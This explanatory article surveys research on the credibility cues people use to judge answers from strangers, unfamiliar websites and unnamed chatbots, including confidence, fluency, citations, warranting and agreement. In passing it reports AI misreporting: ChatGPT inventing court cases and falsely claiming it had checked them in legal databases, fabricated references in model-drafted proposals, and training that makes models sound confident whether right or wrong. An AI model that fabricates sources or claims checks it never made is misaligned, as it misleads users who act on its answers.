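# Which credibility cues people rely on when a chatbot has no reputation

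## How to judge an answer from a source you know nothing about

People learn most of what they know from others, and they usually know something about the source. Psychologists, philosophers and communication researchers have studied how people judge an answer when they don't, whether it comes from a stranger, a web page or, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a chatbot. Much of this work concerns cues, meaning anything a reader can observe about an answer or its source and use to judge whether the answer is right. Examples include a confident tone, a doctor's name at the top of the page, a link, and agreement from four other people.

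Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, has a bad back and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen. The answer she finds is that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and, over more than a few days, strain the kidneys, so paracetamol is usually the safer choice. She gets this answer, word for word, from a stranger's post on a health forum, a website she has never visited before, and an unnamed chatbot. The advice is equally sound in all three places, but the other information she can see differs.

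| Kind of cue | Stranger on a forum | Unfamiliar website | Unnamed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of the message | Spelling, tone, length, signs of doubt | Prose, layout, adverts | Clean, even prose, confident or hedged |
| Identity of the source | Username, join date, claimed experience with the drug | Site name, "About" page, perhaps an author | At most a label saying that a machine wrote it |
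| Evidence attached | Perhaps a link, perhaps a personal story | References, links, a review date | Perhaps links, perhaps a phrase like "guidelines advise" |
| Checks from outside | Replies and votes from other users, the stranger's older posts | What other sites say about this one | What other sources say about the claim, how the chatbot did on earlier questions |

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus compares reading a chatbot's output to reading a post by an unknown user or a claim on a random website. In each case, the user sees a claim, has no real relationship with whatever produced it, and ends up believing it or not.

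Readers of a health forum may not be able to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the advice. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, showed people advice about diabetes and back pain, some written by humans and some by a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. They found little evidence that people could tell which was which, and neither living with the condition nor basic training in spotting machine text made a difference. So a reader who trusts a post because its writer seems to have been through the same thing may be trusting text from a chatbot.

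### Four kinds of cue

Manner is how the message reads, including how easily people can read and understand it (fluency) and any wording that marks uncertainty (hedges), such as "I'm not sure, but". Identity is who or what produced the message, including any name, credential, institution or brand.

It helps to distinguish inspectable evidence from authority phrases, which can look similar. Inspectable evidence is a link, document or excerpt that lets the reader check a specific claim, while an authority phrase invokes research, experts or reports without giving the reader anything to inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that gives an application deadline and credits it to the agency's official notice. Mentioning the notice only suggests authority, but a link to it would let the user check the deadline.

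Outside checks use information from beyond the answer itself. They include whether independent sources agree, how accurate the source has been in the past, and what the reader finds through lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about it and its claims.

School guides to online information use different categories. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) reviews five traditional criteria that Metzger, Flanagin and Medders identified: accuracy, authority, objectivity, currency and scope. Accuracy is an odd criterion to include, since it is what the reader is trying to find out. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders also found that people take shortcuts. People favour familiar names, content that others have endorsed, and content that confirms what they already believe, and they mark down sources that violate their expectations or seem to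 be selling something. Agreement with one's own beliefs is the only check a reader can always make, but it depends on the reader as much as on the answer, so it does not fit neatly into the four kinds.

### Trusting, relying and being right

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, a distinction Biswas and Lin take from the study of how people work with machines. Shulman and colleagues use a standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Reliance is acting on the answer. A person can easily have one without the other. The woman with the bad back may think little of chatbots and still skip the ibuprofen because she loses nothing by skipping it, or she may believe the answer and take the ibuprofen anyway because her back hurts.

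Credibility, which is narrower than trust, is how believable a reader judges a source or message to be, whether or not it is accurate. Reputation is what the reader or other people know about the source's past conduct and accuracy, and a chatbot with no name has none. Overreliance is acting on wrong answers. Anyone who relies on a fallible source will sometimes do this, so the interesting measure is how much overreliance a reader could have avoided with the cues available.

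Two measures, which can vary independently, describe how good a person's trust is. Calibration is how closely their stated or felt confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. Discrimination is the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones. If a source is right 60% of the time, a reader who gives each answer a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. A reader who gives the right answers a 95% chance and the wrong ones 85% discriminates a little but is badly overconfident.

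Kubsch (2026) draws a related distinction in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, using two terms from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound output from unsound output. The criterion is how convincing output must be before the reader believes it. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes may well raise the criterion, but it applies equally to right and wrong answers, so there is no reason for it to improve sensitivity.

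Kubsch uses "calibrated" in a different sense, judging readers against the evidence they have. In this sense, a reader who accepts a false claim is still calibrated if nothing they know counts against it. That seems a fair standard for deciding whether to blame the reader. It is less useful for finding out which cues predict accuracy, because that has to be measured by the share of answers that are actually right.

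### What a citation is worth

Cue validity is how well a cue separates right answers from wrong ones. The likelihood ratio puts a number on it: how often the cue appears with right answers, divided by how often it appears with wrong ones. At a ratio of 1 the cue carries no information. **All the numbers in the following example are invented.**

Take 100 answers from websites of some familiar sort, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Before looking for cues, a reader should give any one of them a probability of 0.6. Suppose a citation appears with 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. That makes 36 right answers with a citation and 8 wrong ones, so among the 44 cited answers the share that is right is 36/44, or about 0.82. The same sum in odds:

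- odds before seeing the citation: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5
- likelihood ratio: 0.6 / 0.2 = 3
- odds after seeing the citation: 1.5 × 3 = 4.5
- probability: 4.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.82

A missing citation is also informative. Of the 56 answers without one, 24 are right, or about 43%. A reader who has absorbed these rates, probably without counting, gives cited answers an 82% chance of being right and uncited ones 43%, and is both calibrated and able to discriminate.

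Suppose a machine answers the same 100 questions, again getting 60 right, but attaches a citation to 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. That gives 54 right answers with citations and 36 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the probability that a cited answer is right is 54/90, or 0.6, the same as before the reader saw the citation. A reader who keeps the old habit still estimates 82%, and is overconfident by about 22 points on every cited answer. On the ten answers without a citation, the same habit makes the reader underconfident by about 17 points. Average confidence over the whole set is about 78%, for a source that is right 60% of the time. Citations also no longer help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because they are equally common on both.

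A cue that readers learned to use elsewhere can meet one of three fates in a new kind of source.

- **Removed:** the cue no longer appears. The chatbot has no join date and no older posts to look through.
- **Faked:** the cue appears regardless of accuracy, like the citation above.
- **Intact:** the cue still appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

The true probability is 0.6 whether a cue is removed or faked. Readers who notice that a cue is missing can look for another one, but they won't see a need to if the cue is faked.

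A cue can lose some of its value as evidence without losing all of it. If the machine cited sources for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the ratio would be 1.5 and a citation would raise the probability that an answer is right from 0.6 to about 0.69. The citation would still be evidence, but weaker evidence than the reader thinks. One citation can also supply two cues of different value. The first is its presence, and the second is whether the cited page exists and supports the claim. Kubsch reports a check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding in the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. A reader would have learned very little from noticing that the proposals had references, but a good deal from looking them up.

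A chatbot can fake confidence without intending to deceive. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, compares a model's confident false statements to those of an uncooperative human speaker, but without the intent. It points to training as a cause. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, which pushes the answers towards confidence, probably because raters find confident answers more helpful. Right and wrong answers could therefore easily sound confident at similar rates.

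### Why a cue carries information, and when it stops

A footnote doesn't make a claim true, so the old ratio of 3 needs an explanation. Several theories offer one, and they have different implications for a source that writes well without effort.

Carl Hovland and colleagues, who studied persuasion for the US War Department during the Second World War and later at Yale, split a source's credibility into expertise (whether it is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether it is likely to say what it knows). On this view, a cue matters to readers when it seems to bear on one of the two. With a chatbot, the cues to expertise are mostly in the prose. Magnus calls judging by them "plausibility of style": if someone can write like a physicist, that is some reason to believe them about physics. This works tolerably well among humans, since learning to write like a physicist usually involves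 learning some physics. But a program trained on a large share of everything written can pick up the style of any field, including fields where its answers are poor. The expertise part of Hovland's theory therefore predicts that readers will find a fluent chatbot credible, but the theory concerns persuasion, not whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

The trustworthiness half of credibility applies less well to a chatbot. Magnus argues that sincerity requires a distinction between what one believes and what one says, and that a chatbot, having no beliefs in the usual sense, cannot be sincere or insincere. The company behind it has interests, but someone using an unnamed chatbot does not know which company that is.

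Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, start from a similar pair, competence and benevolence, and ask how people manage to benefit from listening to others. Speakers' interests rarely match their listeners' exactly, and speakers sometimes gain by misleading. If listeners could not protect themselves, they would stop benefiting from communication and stop listening. They propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this protection, which they call epistemic vigilance, some directed at the source and some at the content.

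People judge whether to trust a source largely by its reputation. When people deal with each other repeatedly, a lie that helps the liar now hurts them later, because others stop believing them. When people don't know a source's history, they rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made with no time limit. The correlation shows that people's quick judgments are consistent with their slower ones, but it doesn't measure whether either is correct.

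Vigilance towards content means checking whether a claim fits with what you already believe. To understand a sentence, you have to call up some related beliefs, and in doing so you notice any clash between them and the sentence. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Gil, whom you believe to be a doctor. Lucy tells you that he is 22. Since you know how long medical training takes, you have to give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy.

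This theory implies that the two halves of vigilance will work very differently on a source that writes well without effort. Readers have little evidence for judging the source itself. A single wrong answer does the chatbot no harm, and an unnamed chatbot has no reputation with the reader to lose. Even a named chatbot's reputation is a poor guide because, as Magnus observes, chatbots are "moving targets": engineers may adjust or retrain the system between visits, and its accuracy also varies with the topic and the phrasing of the question. Magnus also argues that a chatbot is not the sort of thing that could be an authority, since it models only discourse and not the world. That argument looks weaker. Magnus discusses a model trained on records of Othello games that did develop an internal picture of the board, but sets it aside because its training data contained only games. Some chatbots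 also now search the web and return links, which partly answers the complaint that they cannot consult sources.

Readers who know nothing about a source can still judge what an answer says, but only against what they already know. If a woman asks a chatbot about painkillers and kidneys, and the answer fits something she remembers her doctor saying, she has some reason to accept it. If she knows nothing about kidneys, a false answer would seem just as plausible to her. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests a deeper problem, which is that the optimisation that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past people's vigilance. Testing this hypothesis requires experiments that compare the errors people catch in a chatbot's answers with those they catch in the same answers from a person.

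In the economic model Michael Spence published in 1973, a cue, or signal, separates able people from less able ones when sending it takes the less able more effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carefully tailored job application takes a good programmer 4 units of effort and a poor one 16, and that the job is worth 10 units to each. Only the good programmer applies, so the employer can tell them apart. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) analyses what happens when AI reduces this mental effort. If the application takes everyone the same effort, the employer can no longer tell them apart. If AI halves the effort for both, to 2 and 8, the signal can still work, but within tighter limits. Both programmers will now apply for the job worth 10, and the application separates them only if the job is worth between 2 and 8.

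Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that tailored proposals lost nearly all their value as a credibility cue for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers they hired. In proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, more effort went with less tailoring. The paper also simulates a market in which nobody can signal at all. Employers in that simulation hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less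 often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, but these figures call for more caution than the observed results.

The employers in that study had money at stake and saw how the jobs turned out, and they adjusted. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen often never learns whether the answer was right, and so has less chance to unlearn an old habit. The employers couldn't judge ability well from reputation either. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could observe about a worker, including standing on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

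Spence's workers differ in how hard a signal is for them to produce, but the same chatbot writes both right and wrong answers, with about the same few seconds of computing. Judged by effort alone, anything it can simply write, such as a well-turned paragraph or an authority phrase, should therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1. A cue might still go with accuracy for some other reason. For example, a chatbot's hedges would be informative if training had tied them to the questions it gets wrong, but that would have to be measured.

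Warranting theory concerns the kind of evidence a machine cannot simply write. Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed it in 2002 to explain how people who meet online decide what to believe about each other. The theory holds that information counts for more when the person it describes could not easily have manipulated it, so a friend's comment on someone's profile should outweigh what that person wrote. Some claims, such as a real name, are partial warrants because the person supplies them but others can look them up. Support for the theory is mixed. In experiments with mock Facebook profiles, friends' comments outweighed the owner's own statements about physical attractiveness but not about being outgoing, perhaps because people think others know their own personalities best.

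By this standard, everything inside the chat window is weak evidence, including a chatbot's assurance that it has checked. Magnus recounts how a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and the program had replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. A citation is a partial warrant that becomes useful when the reader follows it to a page the chatbot did not write. *Warranting via Ventriloquism*, which applies the theory to impressions of a restaurant, defines warranting value by how immune to manipulation people perceive information to be, and those perceptions can be wrong. A reader can mistake an unopened reference for outside evidence when it is only more text from the chatbot.

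The last of these theories describes what readers do, not what they should do. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) traces credibility judgments to four features a technology can offer: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability (MAIN). Each supplies cues that trigger heuristics (stored rules of thumb), which lead to a judgment, often without the reader noticing. For instance, a long message can trigger the rule that length implies strength. Readers use a heuristic when the cue is in view, the rule comes readily to mind, and the rule seems relevant to the task.

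Several of Sundar's heuristics apply closely to chatbots. Under the machine heuristic, people assume that a machine is objective and free of ideological bias. In an experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, people read identical online news stories and rated them higher when they believed a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. They liked the stories best when they believed other users had selected them, which Sundar attributes to a bandwagon heuristic, where people think something is good because others do. By contrast, the social presence heuristic leads people to treat a program that talks as a social being. Sundar expected the machine and social presence heuristics to alternate, with the first helping credibility when people want objectivity and the second when the matter is emotional.

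A chatbot that writes conversational prose could trigger either one, and it can produce answers of any length. This is an extrapolation, because Sundar wrote long before such systems existed. The risk is that readers will trust a chatbot's medical advice because they believe machines are objective. That belief is reasonable when a machine is counting clicks or sorting headlines by date, but readers can't judge from that experience whether the medical advice is correct.

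### Whether trust needs cues at all

Some philosophers hold that people may believe what they are told without first looking for cues that it is credible. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they are entitled to trust others in this way. In Tyler Burge's modern version, a person may accept what someone presents as true if it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons to reject it. One argument for this view is that it is hard to see how words could have settled into shared meanings if most statements were not true.

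Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people made-up facts about Hopi vocabulary, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. When the experimenters distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. This seemed to suggest that people believe a statement first and need extra effort to doubt it.

If an answer already has a 0.95 probability of being correct, a citation with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that only to about 0.98, so a reader who ignored citations would lose little. Chatbots may be fairly close to that starting probability on some questions. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. The rest passed on safety, but a safe answer can still be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

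Sperber and colleagues doubt the Hopi experiment because learning that a Monishna is not a star has no consequences for anyone, so people have no reason to keep track of it. When other researchers repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also see a logical gap in the idea that people trust by default and examine claims only when circumstances call for it, because noticing those circumstances already takes vigilance.

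Their most useful reply explains why the starting probability that a speaker is honest is high. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide, almost without thinking, because each watches the others a little. Similarly, speakers are mostly honest partly because listeners who check and remember what they hear make dishonesty risky. On this account, a reader may trust a source by default where enough people are checking it.

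The default argument becomes doubtful here for an unnamed chatbot. Developers' tests, competition and public complaints may help keep its answers reliable, much as watchful listeners do for human speech, and where they do, accepting an answer without much thought can be sensible. But a user has trouble telling how far this has happened. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, Magnus points out, it may have improved in general, or its makers may have patched that one answer. Even if only one medical answer in ten or twenty is unsafe, the woman with the lisinopril can't tell which one would hurt her, though she will probably come to no harm by accepting whatever she reads.

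## Experiments with unfamiliar people, websites and anonymous authors

People can often tell how confident a stranger sounds even when they can't tell whether the stranger's advice is right. The effect of that confidence is hard to study in ordinary conversation because people who sound confident often do know more, so a listener who follows them may be responding to their knowledge or their tone. Experimenters therefore invent advisers, witnesses and web pages, and change one cue at a time.

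### Confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of 24 stocks was to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser always predicted the same direction as the moderate one but with 15 points more confidence, so a 65% chance of a rise became 80%. Both got the direction right for 18 stocks, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the extreme adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the last of three experiments, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, which means they assume that a more confident adviser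 knows more and is right more often.

Price and Stone considered an explanation more charitable to the students. When a stock did go up, the adviser who had said 80% was closer to the truth than the one who had said 65%. A student comparing them stock by stock would see the extreme adviser do better 18 times and worse 6 times, and would have to notice how much worse those six were to prefer the moderate one. The students also seem to have had no money at stake in the choice, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*.

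Following the more confident person can work very well. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, put 56 students into pairs and asked them to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a facial composite, like those police make from a witness's description. Partners could talk but couldn't see each other's composites. In the key trials, one composite was a good likeness of the suspect and the other resembled nobody in particular. Each student earned 40p if both picked the suspect, 20p if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

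The student with the good likeness persuaded the other on 61% of trials, while the student with the poor one did so on 32%. Students with a poor likeness ended up choosing the suspect 60% of the time, compared with 7% for people in a pilot study who worked alone from the same composites. Students with a poor likeness also sometimes misled their partners. People with a good likeness found the suspect on 73% of trials when alone but on only 66% after talking to a partner. In a second experiment, 82 students matched simple shapes for size, and the better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials, while the less-informed partner did so on 8%. A third experiment found similar effects face to face and over instant messaging, so people seem to rely mostly on the words themselves.

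These pairs had no reason to bluff, because they won or lost together. Pulford and colleagues contrast them with a used-car dealer who promises that a car has years left in it. The dealer loses nothing by sounding sure, and Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe research suggesting that some advisers overstate their confidence on purpose because they expect to gain.

An honest speaker's confidence can mislead too. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study in which the average correlation between confidence and accuracy within a person was 0.48, meaning that people tended to be surer of the answers they got right. They doubted that this would hold for witnesses of a crime, who are under stress and may feel they ought to know because they were there. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how police could make a witness more confident in a mistaken identification. An officer might show the witness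 a line-up made up only of suspects, hear a hesitant identification, and reply that it was clearly right. The witness would be surer the next time anyone asked, and by the trial the jury would see someone honestly and confidently accuse the wrong person. A witness's confidence is therefore better evidence if someone records it at the first identification, before anyone has commented on the choice.

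### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

Confident speakers lose more credibility than uncertain ones when listeners learn that they were wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett (2007) summarises in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. They had 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness made a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. In a second experiment, 103 people first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, then switched to the less confident one after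 learning that both had been wrong about something else that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney interpret such results to mean that listeners with nothing else to go on assume a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy. Once listeners see evidence of how well the two match, they judge the speaker by that evidence.

This correction requires feedback, because a listener who never learns the outcomes sees only how sure the speaker is. Sah and colleagues tested this by asking people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant got advice from one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong over five photographs. Participants rated the adviser's credibility, and the experimenters measured how far participants moved their guesses towards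 the advice. For instance, someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 75% of the distance.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each photograph. They gave the confident adviser the highest credibility rating when right (4.00 out of 5) and the lowest when wrong (2.23). They rated the unsure adviser 3.67 when right and 2.84 when wrong. In the second study, 377 people got free feedback on the adviser, got none, or could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most they could earn on each one. The figures in the table are averages across right and wrong advisers.

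| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility rating: confident / unsure adviser | Distance moved towards the advice: confident / unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 / 3.62 (no reliable difference) | 72% / 63% (no reliable difference) |
| None | 3.54 / 3.20 | 93% / 60% |
| For sale | No reliable difference | 77% / 54% |

Without feedback, people rated the right and the wrong advisers as equally accurate. When they could buy feedback, they did so only 22% of the time. An adviser's confidence discouraged them from buying feedback that could have shown the confidence was unjustified. With a confident adviser, 35% of participants bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% with an unsure one.

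People's ratings of their adviser also differed from how they used the advice. Those with no feedback rated the confident and accurate adviser 3.54, well below the 4.41 given by people who could see the adviser's accuracy. But they moved about as far towards the advice, 89% of the distance compared with 84%. People who could buy feedback rated confident advisers no higher than unsure ones, yet followed them more. Asking these participants whom they trusted would therefore have underestimated how much a confident tone swayed them. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the movement may only reflect participants having no other information.

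Even free feedback may fail to correct an impression if the speaker showed confidence through their manner. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between two possible partners for a task with prize money. Half read a statement from each candidate, one claiming to have beaten the vast majority on a practice round and the other expecting a below-average score. The other half watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sprawled across the neighbouring chairs and spoke boldly while the other hunched forward and spoke softly. At first, about two thirds of people preferred the confident candidate in both formats.

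Then the experimenters revealed that both candidates had scored below average. Of the people who had read the statements, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one. A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave nearly the same split. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A score could contradict the written boast, but an arm over a chair doesn't express a definite level of certainty. If they are right, it should help if sources state their confidence in a form that the outcome can prove wrong.

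Advisers can express uncertainty without losing much credibility, depending on how they do it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) covers 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after getting advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not give lower ratings to those who gave a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. Such statements show how uncertain the adviser is, whereas "not sure" may just suggest ignorance. (The later section on tone covers how readers respond to the same kinds of wording from chatbots.) Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking even saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself was highly certain.

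### Ease of reading

People also respond, often without knowing it, to how easily they can take in a message. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list influences on this ease that have no bearing on whether a statement is true, including the contrast between print and background, the font, handwriting, sound quality and how familiar a speaker's accent is.

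*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* reports the standard experiment, in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. The students judged statements true more often when they were in the more visible colours. The effect was about 0.13 of a standard deviation, roughly a quarter of the usual effect of having seen a statement before, so it would rarely change the mind of anyone who knew where the city was.

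Readers have to interpret what it means when a sentence feels easy to read. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate ease with falsehood. The usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. If people can learn the opposite rule, they may have learned the usual one from experience. True statements are probably repeated more often than any one false version of them, so familiar claims would tend to be true. This would make repetition a somewhat valid cue to truth, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to colour contrast.

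Wording affects what readers think of the author. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, notes that most undergraduates admit to using more complicated vocabulary to look intelligent. In three experiments he varied the complexity of texts, and readers judged an author less intelligent when the text was more complex. A hard-to-read font had the same effect even when the words were unchanged. But when readers could see an obvious and irrelevant cause for the difficulty, such as a printer low on toner, they discounted the difficulty and even overcorrected for it.

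These experiments show that readers use ease of reading as a credibility cue, but they don't measure whether easy texts are more accurate in ordinary life. Clear explanations may once have been more accurate, since a human writer usually has to learn a subject to explain it well. But legible type requires no knowledge of the subject, and a writer who has misunderstood the subject can still write simple sentences about it. Ease is therefore hard to fake only when the subject is difficult and the reader can tell that the explanation is coherent.

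### A record of being right, and agreement

Even small children use past accuracy to choose between strangers. Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005) ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, one unfamiliar adult named everyday objects correctly and another got them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The two adults then gave different names to an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds sought and accepted the name from the adult who had been right, while three-year-olds showed no such preference. Both ages preferred an adult who knew the names of things to one who said they did not know.

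Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues (2007) made the informants' records less clear-cut. The better informant was right 100% or 75% of the time, and the worse one 25% or 0%. Four-year-olds preferred the better informant in every pairing. Three-year-olds did so only when that informant had made no mistakes, which suggests that they were noticing errors rather than counting them. The children could judge the informants because they already knew the names of familiar objects, such as a ball. An adult can test an unfamiliar source in the same way, by first asking it a question they can already answer.

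Adults often lack such questions, and then they may fall back on whether the source agrees with them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain why this isn't as circular as it sounds. Suppose that a person and an adviser answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *p*, the chance of agreement is

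*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

which rises with *p* as long as the person does better than guessing. A person who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%. That gap of 8 points is noticeable over enough questions. For a person who is right only 59% of the time, the agreement rates are about 55% and 52%, and the better adviser is hard to pick out. So agreement is least useful as a cue to the people who most need advice.

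In Jaquiery and Yeung's nine experiments, which included 360 people after exclusions, participants were 71% accurate at judging which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, and 59% accurate at saying whether a historical event came before or after a given date. They met two computer-generated advisers in turn and then chose which one to hear from. Without feedback, they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time on the dots task, a little better than chance. On the dates task they did so 45% of the time, no better than chance, though they had far fewer questions to learn from. With feedback on the dates task, they chose the more accurate adviser 67% of the time.

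Without feedback, people also preferred an adviser who agreed with them more often, choosing that adviser 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. With feedback, they chose that adviser 52% of the time. The difference between the groups in the dots task could be due to chance, so the evidence that feedback removes this preference is suggestive at best.

The clearest result came from a version in which people placed events on a timeline and chose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. The accurate adviser missed the true year by about 4 years on average, while the agreeable one missed by about 16 because it stayed close to the participant's own guess. During the learning phase, the accurate adviser's advice cut people's errors by nearly 10 years and the agreeable adviser's by about a year and a half. People chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time when they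 received feedback, but split evenly when they didn't, with some always choosing one adviser and some always the other.

A source can fake a record of accuracy only by being right repeatedly in front of someone who can check. Agreement with the listener is much easier to fake, since the source only has to find out first what the listener thinks. Agreement is not evidence of accuracy if the source's answer depends on the listener's, and it is weak evidence if the two share a misconception. Agreement among several strangers can also be weak evidence, because they may all have read the same page.

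### Websites

An unfamiliar website offers many cues at once, so researchers have mostly asked people what they noticed. In a Stanford Web Credibility Project study published in 2003, B.J. Fogg and colleagues had 2,684 people compare the credibility of two live sites on the same kind of subject, such as health or travel, and explain their judgments in written comments. The look of the site came up most often, in 46.1% of comments, followed by the structure of the information at 28.5%. The accuracy of the information came up in 14.3%, the site's name or reputation in 14.1%, and the identity of whoever ran it in 8.8%.

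The 46.1% is a share of comments, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of people trust a site because it looks good. People comment on what stands out, and someone who knows little about mortgages can say more about a mortgage site's layout than about its advice. Knowledge of the subject seems to affect what people comment on. In a companion study of health and finance specialists, fewer than one in ten of the health experts' comments concerned visual design.

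Professional design was once expensive enough to suggest that an organisation with money and some permanence stood behind a site, though it was never strong evidence that the site's claims were right. Ready-made templates now provide the same look cheaply. More respectable cues, such as a named source and a date, are also weak evidence of accuracy. Heleen Kunst and colleagues (2002) compared such features with the accuracy of what websites said about five common health topics, and found correlations that were slight or at best moderate.

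In a 2007 experiment, Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin found that people's reports of how much they verified online information did not match the checking the researchers observed. People can easily overstate how much they check because they know they should. Watching people at work is more informative, which led researchers to study professional fact-checkers.

### Anonymous authors

Experimenters can test how much a source's name matters by giving readers the same news story with and without the name, leaving the other cues in place. Results have varied. Ronald Smith titled his 2007 paper *Impact of Unnamed Sources on Credibility Not Certain*. Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson (2009) found that anonymous sources lowered the credibility of stories, and Ivanka Pjesivac and Rachel Rui (2014) found the same among readers in both the United States and China. On balance, readers seem to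 find a story less credible when its source is unnamed, though the difference is not always large.

These experiments can't show whether readers are right to do so, because they hold the content of the story constant and so can't measure accuracy. A name lets other people check who the source is and question them, and it exposes the source to blame for a false statement. But sources who ask for anonymity are sometimes the only people who have the information. When a newspaper quotes an anonymous source, the reporter and usually an editor know the name, and the paper risks its own reputation. Those safeguards can substitute for a name only if the reader knows the paper, since anyone could type "a senior official said" on an unfamiliar site.

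Wikipedia articles usually have many authors, most of them unknown to the reader, but the site keeps a public record of every edit. Aniket Kittur, Bongwon Suh and Ed Chi (2008) tested whether showing people a summary of that record would change their trust. The summary was a graphic that included how stable the text had been and how much of it came from anonymous users. Across several kinds of article, readers' trust rose when the history looked stable and came from established editors, and fell when it looked unstable. The full history was already a click away from each article, but the effect appeared when the experimenters showed readers a summary.

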